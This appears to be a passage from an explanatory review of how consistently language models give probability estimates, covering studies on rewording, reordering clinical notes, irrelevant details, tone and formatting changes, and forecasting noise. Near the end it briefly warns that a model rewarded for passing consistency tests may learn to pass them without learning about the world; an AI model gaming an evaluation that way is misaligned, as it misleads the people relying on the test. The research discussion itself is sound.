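The researchers judged each method by how well its confidence scores separated true statements from false ones. They divided the rewordings into ten sets, each with a different wording of every statement, and the results were similar for all ten. But the probe's confidence in an individual statement could depend heavily on the wording. For many statements it barely changed, but for others the standard deviation across wordings was as high as 50 points, which is close to the maximum and means that roughly half of the wordings scored near 0% and the rest near 100%.

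An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's estimates average 65% for true statements and 35% for false ones, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. The wording then adds a random error to each estimate, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both follow bell curves, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher estimate than a random false one is

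Φ(30 / √(2 × (15² + 10²))) = Φ(1.18) = 88%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. Every set of wordings gives the same 88%, because each contains errors of the same size. But about 16% of the statements will differ by more than 20 points between any two sets.

Rewording lowers the chance for this model from 92%, the figure without wording errors, to 88%. The score is still stable because the drop is the same in every set, so comparing the sets can't reveal it.

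A ranking measure like this one also misses any shift that raises every estimate equally, even if the shift moves patients' estimates above a threshold.

Accuracy can similarly stay the same when individual answers change. If rewording 100 questions turns eight right answers wrong, eight wrong answers right, and four wrong answers into different wrong ones, 20 answers have changed but accuracy has not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore measures the loss of right answers separately from the correction of wrong ones.

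*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The paper calls such instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. That conclusion is fair for a system that works alone, but if a pathologist reviews every answer, the harm would depend on how many of the changed answers were wrong and how many of those the pathologist caught.

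An average effect can also stay stable while individual results vary across repeated runs of the same text. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) added an instruction to medical prompts to make Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 less overconfident when information was missing. On a subset of 80 items, the original instruction and one rewording each reduced unsafe answers by 29.4 percentage points, and a second rewording reduced them by 28.1. But when the researchers ran the test five times at a temperature of 0.8, all five runs agreed on only 68% of the individual results, so a doctor could not have counted on the benefit for a single patient.

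### Tests of newer models

Most tests of 2026 models reword something other than the case, or report only an average. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged how exposed 1,000 work tasks are to automation. When GPT-5.4 reworded the instructions in three ways, 84% to 89% of the tasks kept their original label of exposed or not exposed. On a finer scale, at least 96% stayed within one level of the original rating, so most of the tasks that changed label were probably borderline.

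*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 285 short dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting in from the rain first. Two other models checked the new versions. Across the four models tested, rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. The paper notes that other rewordings might still have an effect. Individual choices may also have changed without shifting the average.

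*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) comes closer to measuring probabilities. It used GPT-5.4 to forecast 50 events from the betting site Polymarket. The system lists the factors that bear on an event and gives each a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Different runs often described the same factor in different words. For example, "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" and "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry" both refer to a price that tends to settle near 320 on the day options expire.

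The runs agreed 86% of the time on whether such a factor made the event more or less likely. That is a fair amount of disagreement on such a basic question, but it probably had little effect on the forecasts. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios had a standard deviation of only 0.074 between wordings of the same factor. If these are natural logarithms, that would shift an estimate near 50% by about 2 percentage points. Many of the disagreements must therefore concern factors with a ratio close to 1, which hardly affect the estimate. The runs also used different random seeds, so part of the spread is noise.

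*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also reports that ordinary rewording left probability estimates largely stable. The estimates still changed when the evidence changed, so they were not simply fixed regardless of the input.

These results suggest that wording affects the average estimates of newer models less than it affected GPT-3.5's, but they don't show how much it changes the estimate for a single case. None of these studies gave a 2026 frontier model several checked descriptions of the same case, asked for a probability each time, and compared the differences between its answers with the differences when identical text was repeated. Fluri and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-3.5 in 2023, and running it on current models would cost very little.

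## Reordering the facts and adding details that should not matter

Rewording a note can accidentally change a fact, but moving whole sentences is less risky because each sentence stays the same. The first note about the 71-year-old woman begins with her fever and ends with her diabetes, and the second does the reverse. If a model's estimates differ only because of this change in order, the model has an order effect.

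### Why order can matter to a model

Most language models use a step called attention, which computes for each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. An average doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so this step alone could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Designers therefore give the model information about position, for example by adjusting the attention between two tokens based on the distance between them.

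In models that generate text, each token also draws only on the tokens before it. The model's internal record of the woman's blood pressure can therefore reflect her diabetes in the second note, where the diabetes comes first, but not in the first note, where it comes later. The answer comes after the whole note and can draw on all of it, but the internal records differ between the two versions, so the model has to learn when to ignore order.

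In probability theory, "fever and cough" is the same information as "cough and fever". Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever fact comes first, even if the two overlap. Suppose the woman's risk is 20% before anyone knows about either symptom, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

Fever, then cough: 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.45  
Cough, then fever: 0.25 × 1.6 × 1.125 = 0.45

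Each symptom counts for less when it comes second, because the first has already provided some of the same evidence. The final odds are 0.45 in either order, which is a risk of 31%.

A related idea, exchangeability, concerns the order of the observations themselves. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same values is equally probable. For two observations, this means

P(X₁ = a, X₂ = b) = P(X₁ = b, X₂ = a).

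If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, the probability of red and then blue is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and the probability of blue and then red is 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3. The draws are exchangeable, although the first affects the second.

The order of successive blood pressure readings matters. Readings of 125, 110 and 98 suggest that a patient is getting worse, and the reverse order suggests recovery. A tester can still shuffle the sentences if each one gives the time of its reading, because the times preserve the order of events.

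### Swapping the halves of an appendicitis note

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, tested the effect of order using the records of children with suspected appendicitis, 202 from a hospital in Regensburg and 301 from one in Düsseldorf. A program turned each record into sentences in a fixed order, then made a second version by swapping the first half of the text with the second. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote both versions to sound more natural. Six models then read the rewritten versions and answered yes or no to whether the child had appendicitis.

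| Model | Regensburg: accuracy | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Düsseldorf: accuracy | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75.2% → 51.5% | 7 → 19 | 72.4% → 79.4% | 67 → 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 62.4% | 17 → 19 | 70.8% → 79.7% | 78 → 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% → 58.4% | 36 → 31 | 70.4% → 76.1% | 76 → 44 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.8% → 51.5% | 40 → 75 | 64.8% → 70.1% | 89 → 67 |
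| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% → 47.5% | 21 → 41 | 70.8% → 72.1% | 57 → 44 |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 43.6% → 44.6% | 1 → 4 | 73.1% → 74.1% | 18 → 28 |

Five of the six models lost between 11 and 24 points of accuracy in Regensburg, but all six gained accuracy in Düsseldorf. This is partly because o3-pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" 10 to 16 points more often after the swap in both hospitals. In Düsseldorf 76% of the children had appendicitis, compared with 43% in Regensburg, so an extra "yes" was more likely to be right there.

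The models' gains in accuracy in Düsseldorf don't mean that they were more consistent there. After the swap, GPT-5.5 found 37 more cases and wrongly diagnosed ten more children, so at least 47 of its 301 answers (16%) changed. In Regensburg, where its accuracy fell, the same calculation gives a minimum of 12%.

More "yes" answers can't explain the whole drop in Regensburg. After the swap, MedGemma diagnosed appendicitis in 13% of the children who had it and 20% of those who didn't, which is worse than guessing. In Düsseldorf, it separated the two groups about as well after the swap as before. Both hospitals' notes came from the same template, so such a large difference suggests that something besides order affected the Regensburg results. A system that only extracted the facts and passed them to a conventional classifier still found all 86 cases after the swap, so the notes still contained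 the key facts.

The rewriting step also makes this an imperfect test of order. Bateni and Abdolali compared 31 of the rewritten Regensburg notes with the original records. Only 3.4% of the facts were missing or altered, but 17 of the 31 notes had at least one such error. If errors in a child's two versions were independent, both versions would be fully accurate for only about 20% of children. The two versions also differed in wording, and the study did not control for resampling noise. The changes in the table therefore combine the effects of order, wording, factual errors and possibly noise. Swapping the halves after the rewriting would have avoided the differences in wording and facts.

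*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier study in which order also mattered. Shuffling the inputs lowered performance across several tasks, and adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the drop only slightly.

### Comparing two patients in either order

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, found almost no effect from a different kind of reordering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to read about two patients and pick the one who would die first in intensive care or, in a separate task, break a bone first. A patient's risk score was the share of comparisons with 50 reference patients in which the model picked that patient.

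The researchers ran the comparisons with the two patients in random order, then with the reference patient always first. They measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the risk scores rank correctly. The C-index was between 0.74 and 0.79 for both models on both tasks, and the average difference between the two arrangements was at most 0.004.

One likely reason is that the researchers had also randomized the order during training, which makes a model less likely to favour either position. But an order effect can also leave the C-index unchanged. Suppose a model tends to pick the first patient when the two are similar. Always putting the reference patient first would lower everyone's score. If three patients' scores fell from 60%, 40% and 20% to 50%, 30% and 10%, their ranking and the C-index would stay the same. But if care depended on a 35% threshold,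 the second patient's care would change.

A stricter test would also work for models that grade pairs of answers. It would present every pair in both orders and count how often the choice changed. Either way, the facts about each patient stay in the same order, so this result doesn't conflict with the appendicitis study.

### Two thousand texts in a deliberate order

The largest order effects come from a test in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026). The researchers gave 15 models sets of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, was more common. In each set, 1,100 texts had one label and 900 had the other. The researchers used only texts that two models had classified correctly one at a time, so each text was easy to classify on its own. They presented each set in seven orders.

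For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 82%, and the smallest gap, at 40 points. Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps of about 90 points. Two other models rarely gave a valid answer, so their gaps are based on only a few runs.

Six of the seven orders were deliberate, such as putting all the majority texts first, last or in the middle. Models generally did best when the majority came first. To find out why, the researchers read 222 pieces of written reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200.

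A model that judged only by the first 200 texts would always be right when the majority texts came first and always wrong when they came last. With the texts in random order, it would be right about 92% of the time. The deliberate orders therefore reveal failures that random tests would mostly miss, like the chess positions that Fluri and colleagues searched for. Such orders can still occur in practice, for instance if a website lists its most favourable reviews first.

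Picking the best and worst orders after seeing the results also widens the gap. With about 30 independent runs of each order and an accuracy of 70%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 20 points. That is too small to explain the results, but a 40-point gap still overstates the effect of order.

These numbers probably don't apply to a patient's note, which usually has far fewer than 100 facts. The models mentioned nearly all the texts in their written reasoning when given 100 or 200, but less than 20% when given 2,000. Some order effects remained even with 100 texts, so skipping texts is unlikely to be the only cause of these effects.

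### Which additions change the facts

A note that mentions the woman's eye colour contains one more fact than a note that doesn't, so the two are not equivalent descriptions in the strict sense. The estimate should still stay the same if the added detail D is irrelevant once the rest of the information I is known:

P(E | I, D) = P(E | I).

Whether this holds is a medical question, and a tester can get it wrong. Other changes add no facts at all, so they need no such assumption:

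| Change | Same facts? | Should the estimate stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sentences | Yes, if the sequence of events stays clear | Yes, on the same condition |
| Using capitals or extra spaces | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Adding typing errors | Yes, if every word is still recognizable | Yes, on the same condition |
| Making the tone dramatic or hesitant | Not always | Only if the tone reveals nothing about the symptoms |
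| Adding an unrelated detail | No | Yes, if it really is irrelevant |
| Changing the patient's gender | No | Only if gender doesn't affect the risk |
| Adding an earlier estimate | No | Only if it rests on facts already in the note |

The table assumes that the user wants the model to ignore any clues that order or style might give about the writer.

### Fifty extra details about psychiatric patients

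In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (April 2026), Panda, Bose and Joshi tested whether unrelated details affect a model's score for a patient's risk of hospitalization. They invented 50 patients with 15 features each, including age, diagnosis and a depression rating. They then added unrelated details, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate, five at a time up to 50. Four models scored each of the 11 versions of every patient five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

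The prompts differed in style. One was neutral, one asked for a clinical expert's judgment, one stressed the human impact and one asked for logical, causal reasoning. For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers tested whether scores moved further from the original score as the number of added details grew. These are the p-values, where a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a trend:

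| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgment | Human impact | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Six of the 16 combinations show no significant trend at the usual threshold of 0.05. Panda and colleagues also set a stricter threshold of about 0.004 because they ran many tests, and only eight combinations meet it. Their abstract overstates the result by reporting a significant increase across all models and prompts. GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four models, is the only one with a clear trend under every prompt.

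The measure itself also needs care. For each patient, the researchers averaged the five scores with the added details, averaged the five without them, and took the absolute difference. An absolute difference can't be negative, so random differences don't cancel out when the researchers average over patients. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the scores follow a bell curve, noise alone produces an average difference of

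σ × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5σ.

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the measure would average 2.5 points even if the added details had no effect at all.

The study's measure compares each score with the original score, so it is zero by definition before any details are added. Noise alone would therefore make it jump at the first batch of details and then level off. Panda and colleagues found that the first five details caused the largest jump, but this undermines their inference that models are most sensitive when irrelevant information first appears.

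The significant trends are better evidence, because constant noise can't explain a continued rise after the first batch. But the trends could also appear if the scores became noisier as the profiles grew longer, without shifting on average. Comparing two separate sets of five runs of the original profile would have shown how much of the difference was noise.

Some of the added details may also be relevant. Exercise and relationship status, for example, could plausibly affect the risk of a psychiatric admission, so a small change in the score might be correct.

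The models' explanations are harder to defend. They gave liking vegetables a weight of −0.2, about as much as some clinical features. One response added 0.5 for having a driving licence and called it a "potential barrier to accessing care", though a licence should make care easier to reach. The weights also varied between patients, sometimes changing sign. Two prompts required the listed contributions to add up exactly to the score, which may have encouraged the models to give every detail a weight. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the stated weights may not reflect what actually affected the scores.

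### Tone, typing errors and formatting

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) handled noise better in an earlier study of patient messages, *The Medium is the Message*. They measured how often a model's advice changed when they altered a message, then subtracted how often it changed when they sent the original again. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old. The messages were 61 questions based on invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit.

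Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in an uncertain or colourful tone, and a program added typing errors, extra spaces and other changes. Llama 3 8B also read the models' answers and recorded whether they told the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or get a resource such as a test. The results below are averages over the four models, in percentage points above the resampling rate:

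| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on visiting a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

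A colourful tone had the largest effect, but it is also the change most likely to alter the meaning. A patient who describes pain dramatically may seem to be in worse pain. *Sense and Sensitivity* later addressed this problem by checking whether clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. But worse pain should lead to more care, so seeming to be in worse pain would not explain why some patients who needed a clinician were told to stay at home.

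The clearest evidence of inconsistency is an estimate that changes when only spacing or letter case does, because every word stays the same. These changes can affect a model because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. A common word like "fever" may be a single token, while "FEVER" may split into several. Such changes can happen by accident, such as when a patient leaves caps lock on or copies text from another program.

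The researchers also swapped the patient's gender in cases where it should not have mattered medically. Advice on managing at home changed by 7.8 points more than with resampling, slightly more than for typing errors or any formatting change. Swapping the gender changes a fact about the patient, so the result depends on their judgment that gender was irrelevant.

In a separate test with simulated conversations, the models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every type of change, including changes in capitalization and swapped gender. Noise would not normally lower average accuracy. But it is odd that the drops were so similar across such different changes, and they may partly reflect something else the altered versions had in common.

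### An earlier estimate in the prompt

Hospitals often assess the same patient several times, so a prompt may include the previous estimate. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) measured how much that number affects a model's answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for the probability that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Across prompts, they set the previous estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and kept everything else the same.

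Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points across 4,574 ventilator assessments. The average increase was 24.5 points in a repeat of the test with a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. Random sampling was off, so resampling noise can't explain an effect this large. But in about 30% of the ventilator assessments, the new estimate fell at least once as the earlier estimate rose.

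An earlier estimate can be evidence, because a doctor who put the risk at 90% may have noticed something that isn't in the record. Raising the probability from 37% to 63% would be reasonable if such a warning were about three times as likely for patients who go on to need a ventilator as for those who don't.

But the prompt presented the number as the model's own previous assessment. All the assessments took place within 24 hours of admission, and each prompt already summarized the measurements from the past 24 hours, so a real earlier estimate from the same model would have added almost no information. The two prompts are not strictly equivalent, but a large change in the model's estimate is still hard to justify.

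Supplied numbers that didn't match the eventual outcome also made the estimates less accurate. The average error was 59 points with these numbers and 33 points with numbers that matched (10% for a patient who did not need a ventilator, or 90% for one who did).

Qwen3-8B was a poor predictor even without an earlier estimate. It ranked a patient who needed a ventilator above one who didn't in only about 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. A model that uses the measurements this poorly may rely more on a supplied number than a better model would. Zeng and Zhang ran the 10% to 90% test only on this model. In a broader test of eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters, adding a model's real previous assessment increased the average error of all eight by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

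Redundant evidence had much less effect on average. When the new information only repeated the previous breathing measurements, Qwen3-8B's estimate moved by an average of 0.74 points and stayed exactly the same in 97% of cases. Repeating the measurements adds no facts, so the estimate should never move. In the other 3% of cases, it must have moved by about 25 points on average.

The estimates in the other 97% may have been stable because the model copied its previous number, not because it recognized the repetition. The prompt included that number and let the model keep or revise it. To test whether repetition itself matters, a tester would have to repeat a fact in a note that contains no earlier estimate.

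## What inconsistency means for forecasting

An analyst asks a model for the probability that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the year. One run gives 63% and another gives 77%. She has no reason to prefer either, so she uses the one that came first. Her expected loss in accuracy is the same whether or not the ceasefire holds:

| | Ceasefire holds | Ceasefire fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of 63% | 0.1369 | 0.3969 |
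| Brier score of 77% | 0.0529 | 0.5929 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.0949 | 0.4949 |
| Brier score of 70%, the average forecast | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Cost of using one forecast at random | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

### The cost of random error

The same calculation works for any amount of noise. Let m be the average of the model's forecasts for a question over many runs, e the random error of a single run, and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The Brier score of that run is

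(m + e − y)² = (m − y)² + 2e(m − y) + e².

If e averages zero and has no connection with the outcome, the middle term averages zero. The average of e² is the variance of the error, σ², so

expected Brier score = score of the average forecast + σ².

Noise with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points adds 0.07², or about 0.005, to the expected squared error of a forecast. Because the increase is the square of the standard deviation, noise of 13 points adds about 0.017, while noise of 2 points adds only 0.0004.

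Resampling noise meets both conditions. The errors average zero because m is the average over runs, and they are unrelated to the outcome of the ceasefire because they come from random sampling. A wording effect also counts as noise if people happen to phrase the question differently. But if everyone uses a phrasing that raises the estimates, the shift becomes part of m. It can then make the forecasts better or worse, just as the extra "yes" answers in the appendicitis study were more often right in one hospital than in the other.

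How much inconsistency worsens the Brier score depends on the average variance, so a few cases with wildly different answers can matter more than the typical case. In Fezzi's cancer trial forecasts, the median standard deviation across six runs was about 2 points, which suggests a negligible effect. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials. The variance on such a trial is 0.14 if one of the six answers differs from the other five, and 0.25 if the answers split evenly. Averaged over all the trials, these jumps alone would add between 0.03 and 0.05 to the Brier score.

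DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by giving every trial the same base rate. Noise could therefore explain the whole gap. The other three models in the study scored between 0.101 and 0.130.

### How much noise recent systems have

Few developers publish the spread between runs, but readers can calculate it from how much averaging improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten had a score of 0.1140. The standard deviation between runs is therefore about 7 percentage points, by the same calculation that gave 10.5 points for GPT-5.1 with web search.

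Alur and colleagues attribute the instability to runs that miss an important fact, rely too much on a wrong base rate or produce an odd opinion. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, show how news articles can change a model's answer. They asked models whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. A model correctly answered yes without any articles, taking MATS for an academic programme, but answered no when given articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Two runs of a forecaster that searches the web can differ in the same way if they retrieve different articles.

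Some forecasts are steadier. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. That improvement equals the average squared distance between the models' forecasts and their joint average, summed over the three outcomes, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 4 percentage points per outcome. If each forecast came from a single run, this distance includes both resampling noise and real disagreement, so the noise cannot have been much above 4 points.

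Noise explains only part of the conflict between a system's answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* had the GPT-5.1 system forecast events and, in separate queries, their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average squared error of the sum was 0.047, or a typical miss of 22 points. Independent errors of 10.5 points in the two forecasts would produce a squared error of only 0.022. More than half of the squared error must therefore come from a lasting difference in how the system treats an event and its opposite, and repeating the questions would not remove it.

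By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two similar checks. The first tests whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes are consistent with each other. The second tests whether a more extreme outcome, such as a higher bitcoin price, gets a lower probability than a less extreme one. Both checks compare outcomes of a single event. A model that sees all the outcomes together can adjust its probabilities to be consistent, which it cannot do when each question arrives in a separate session.

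### Where AI forecasters stand

Noise matters more when forecasters are close in skill, as the best ones now are. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

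For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster whose estimates fall 7 points above or below a true probability of 50% loses about 1 point per question. Around a true probability of 10%, the loss is 3.6 points, because the same error lowers a logarithmic score more when the true probability is near 0% or 100%. Noise of 7 points in one team's forecasts would therefore lower its score by more than the current gap.

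Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. On Wilson's leaderboard, which ranks both, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which becomes less reliable over time.

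A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. In the summer, the institute's ranking no longer showed the superforecasters' lead.

Differences between versions of one model are smaller. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast news events, using five ways to reward accurate probabilities. The two best versions, one rewarded by the Brier score and the other by a logarithmic score, had Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653.

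The last column of this table gives the standard deviation of the random error that would cost as much as each gap:

| Comparison | Gap in Brier score | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Brier-trained and log-trained models (Turtel and colleagues) | 0.0005 | 2 points |
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters (Alur and colleagues) | 0.0034 | 6 points |
| Superforecasters and OpenAI's o3 (Alur and colleagues) | 0.0111 | 11 points |
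| Superforecasters and the best AI, market questions, spring 2026 (Good Judgment) | 0.020 | 14 points |
| Superforecasters and the public (Alur and colleagues) | 0.0341 | 18 points |

Noise of 7 points could reverse either of the first two comparisons, and noise of 13 points would cover most of the gap that Good Judgment described. The gaps come from different sets of questions, so they indicate rough sizes but can't be combined into a single ranking.

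The systems at the top of these rankings already remove most of the noise by combining forecasts. Cassi's system combines several models, and according to Metaculus, the bot that won its spring 2026 tournament combined multiple runs. The human benchmarks are combined forecasts too. In the study by Alur and colleagues, the superforecasters' score came from the median of about eight people's forecasts per question.

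A person who asks a model once gets a less accurate forecast than the complete system in that study produced. A single run scored 0.1182, the superforecasters scored 0.1110, and the complete system scored 0.1076, where lower is better. Averaging ten runs accounted for about 40% of the system's improvement over a single run. The rest came from having another model investigate disagreements and from moving the forecasts away from 50%.

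### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If two answers to the same question have independent errors with variance σ², the squared difference between them averages 2σ². Removing this noise and changing nothing else would therefore lower the forecaster's mean squared error by exactly half the average squared difference. A researcher can measure this amount before any outcome is known.

But forecasters also differ in what they know, so consistency may not predict accuracy across real forecasters. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does.

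The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with and without instructions to reason in writing. It used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a model had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

GPT-4o turned these questions into groups that had to satisfy one of ten rules. A group might contain a question and a rewording, or a question and its opposite. A further model call checked that each group really had the intended logical structure. Most forecasters answered 500 groups per rule, with each question in a separate query. Paleka and colleagues then calculated each forecaster's average violation of each rule, using the arbitrage metric and the frequentist metric, and correlated it with the forecaster's Brier score on the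 original questions. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate:

| Rule | Market questions: arbitrage | Market questions: frequentist | News questions: arbitrage | News questions: frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
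| Conditional probabilities, two events | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conditional probabilities, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Consistency across rewordings predicted accuracy fairly well on the market questions but poorly on the news questions. Consistency with the conditional rules predicted it much better on both. For two events, the rule is that P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B). If a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and a 50% chance of being struck down by a court if it passes, the forecaster's probability that both happen must be 20%.

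A likely reason for the difference is that always answering 50% passes the simpler tests but fails the conditional rule, since 50% of 50% is 25%. To satisfy that rule, a forecaster has to judge how two events are related, which is also part of forecasting well.

The correlations are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters, which may not represent later ones. With 12 forecasters, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 runs from about zero to 0.86, and for 0.13 it runs from −0.48 to 0.66, so the results for rewording could differ between the two question sets by chance. The interval for a correlation of 0.92 would run from 0.73 to 0.98, so chance is a poor explanation for the strongest result. These intervals are probably too narrow, since several of the forecasters used the same model with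 different instructions.

The paper's other caveat is that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To see how much general ability might explain, the researchers correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects but includes no forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. MMLU error rates therefore predicted accuracy about as well as the rewording test on the market questions and better on the news questions. The conditional rules predicted accuracy better than MMLU on both sets.

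This evidence doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects conflicts among its own estimates, but the corrections did not reliably improve its accuracy. Models with similar accuracy may also differ in consistency. Turtel and colleagues split their models' errors into systematic bias, lack of information and noise, and found that models with similar scores had different mixtures of the three.

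### Questions that resolve years from now

Despite these limits, consistency tests are attractive for long-range forecasts because they don't require known outcomes. A government planning for the 2030s cannot wait ten years to find out which forecaster to trust. Testing models on past events is quicker, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through a search. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the intended date, even with a date limit on the search tools.

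Paleka and colleagues released a set of questions for this purpose. The set contains 900 questions that GPT-4o wrote on subjects such as politics, science and economics, all with outcomes due by 2028, and 3,000 groups of related questions built from them. Anyone can give the groups to a new forecaster and calculate its consistency violations the same day.

Nobody knows yet whether those violations are related to accuracy over several years, because the correlations come from questions that resolved within a few months. Over longer periods, cautious forecasters might stay closer to 50%, which would make the conditional rules especially useful.

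Training could also make the scores less informative. If developers reward a model for passing consistency tests, it may learn to pass them without learning anything about the world, as Paleka and colleagues warn. Once the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to check whether the forecasters with the fewest violations were also the most accurate, if they saved the forecasts.

### A superhuman player that rates rotated boards differently

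Even if better forecasters tend to be more consistent, great skill may not make these tests unnecessary. Chess programs have been far better than people for years, but one that Fluri and colleagues tested in 2023, Leela Chess Zero, was still sometimes inconsistent. It usually gave similar evaluations to a position and its rotated or mirrored versions, but in the worst examples in the paper, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. The researchers ran the engine without randomness, so resampling did not cause these differences.

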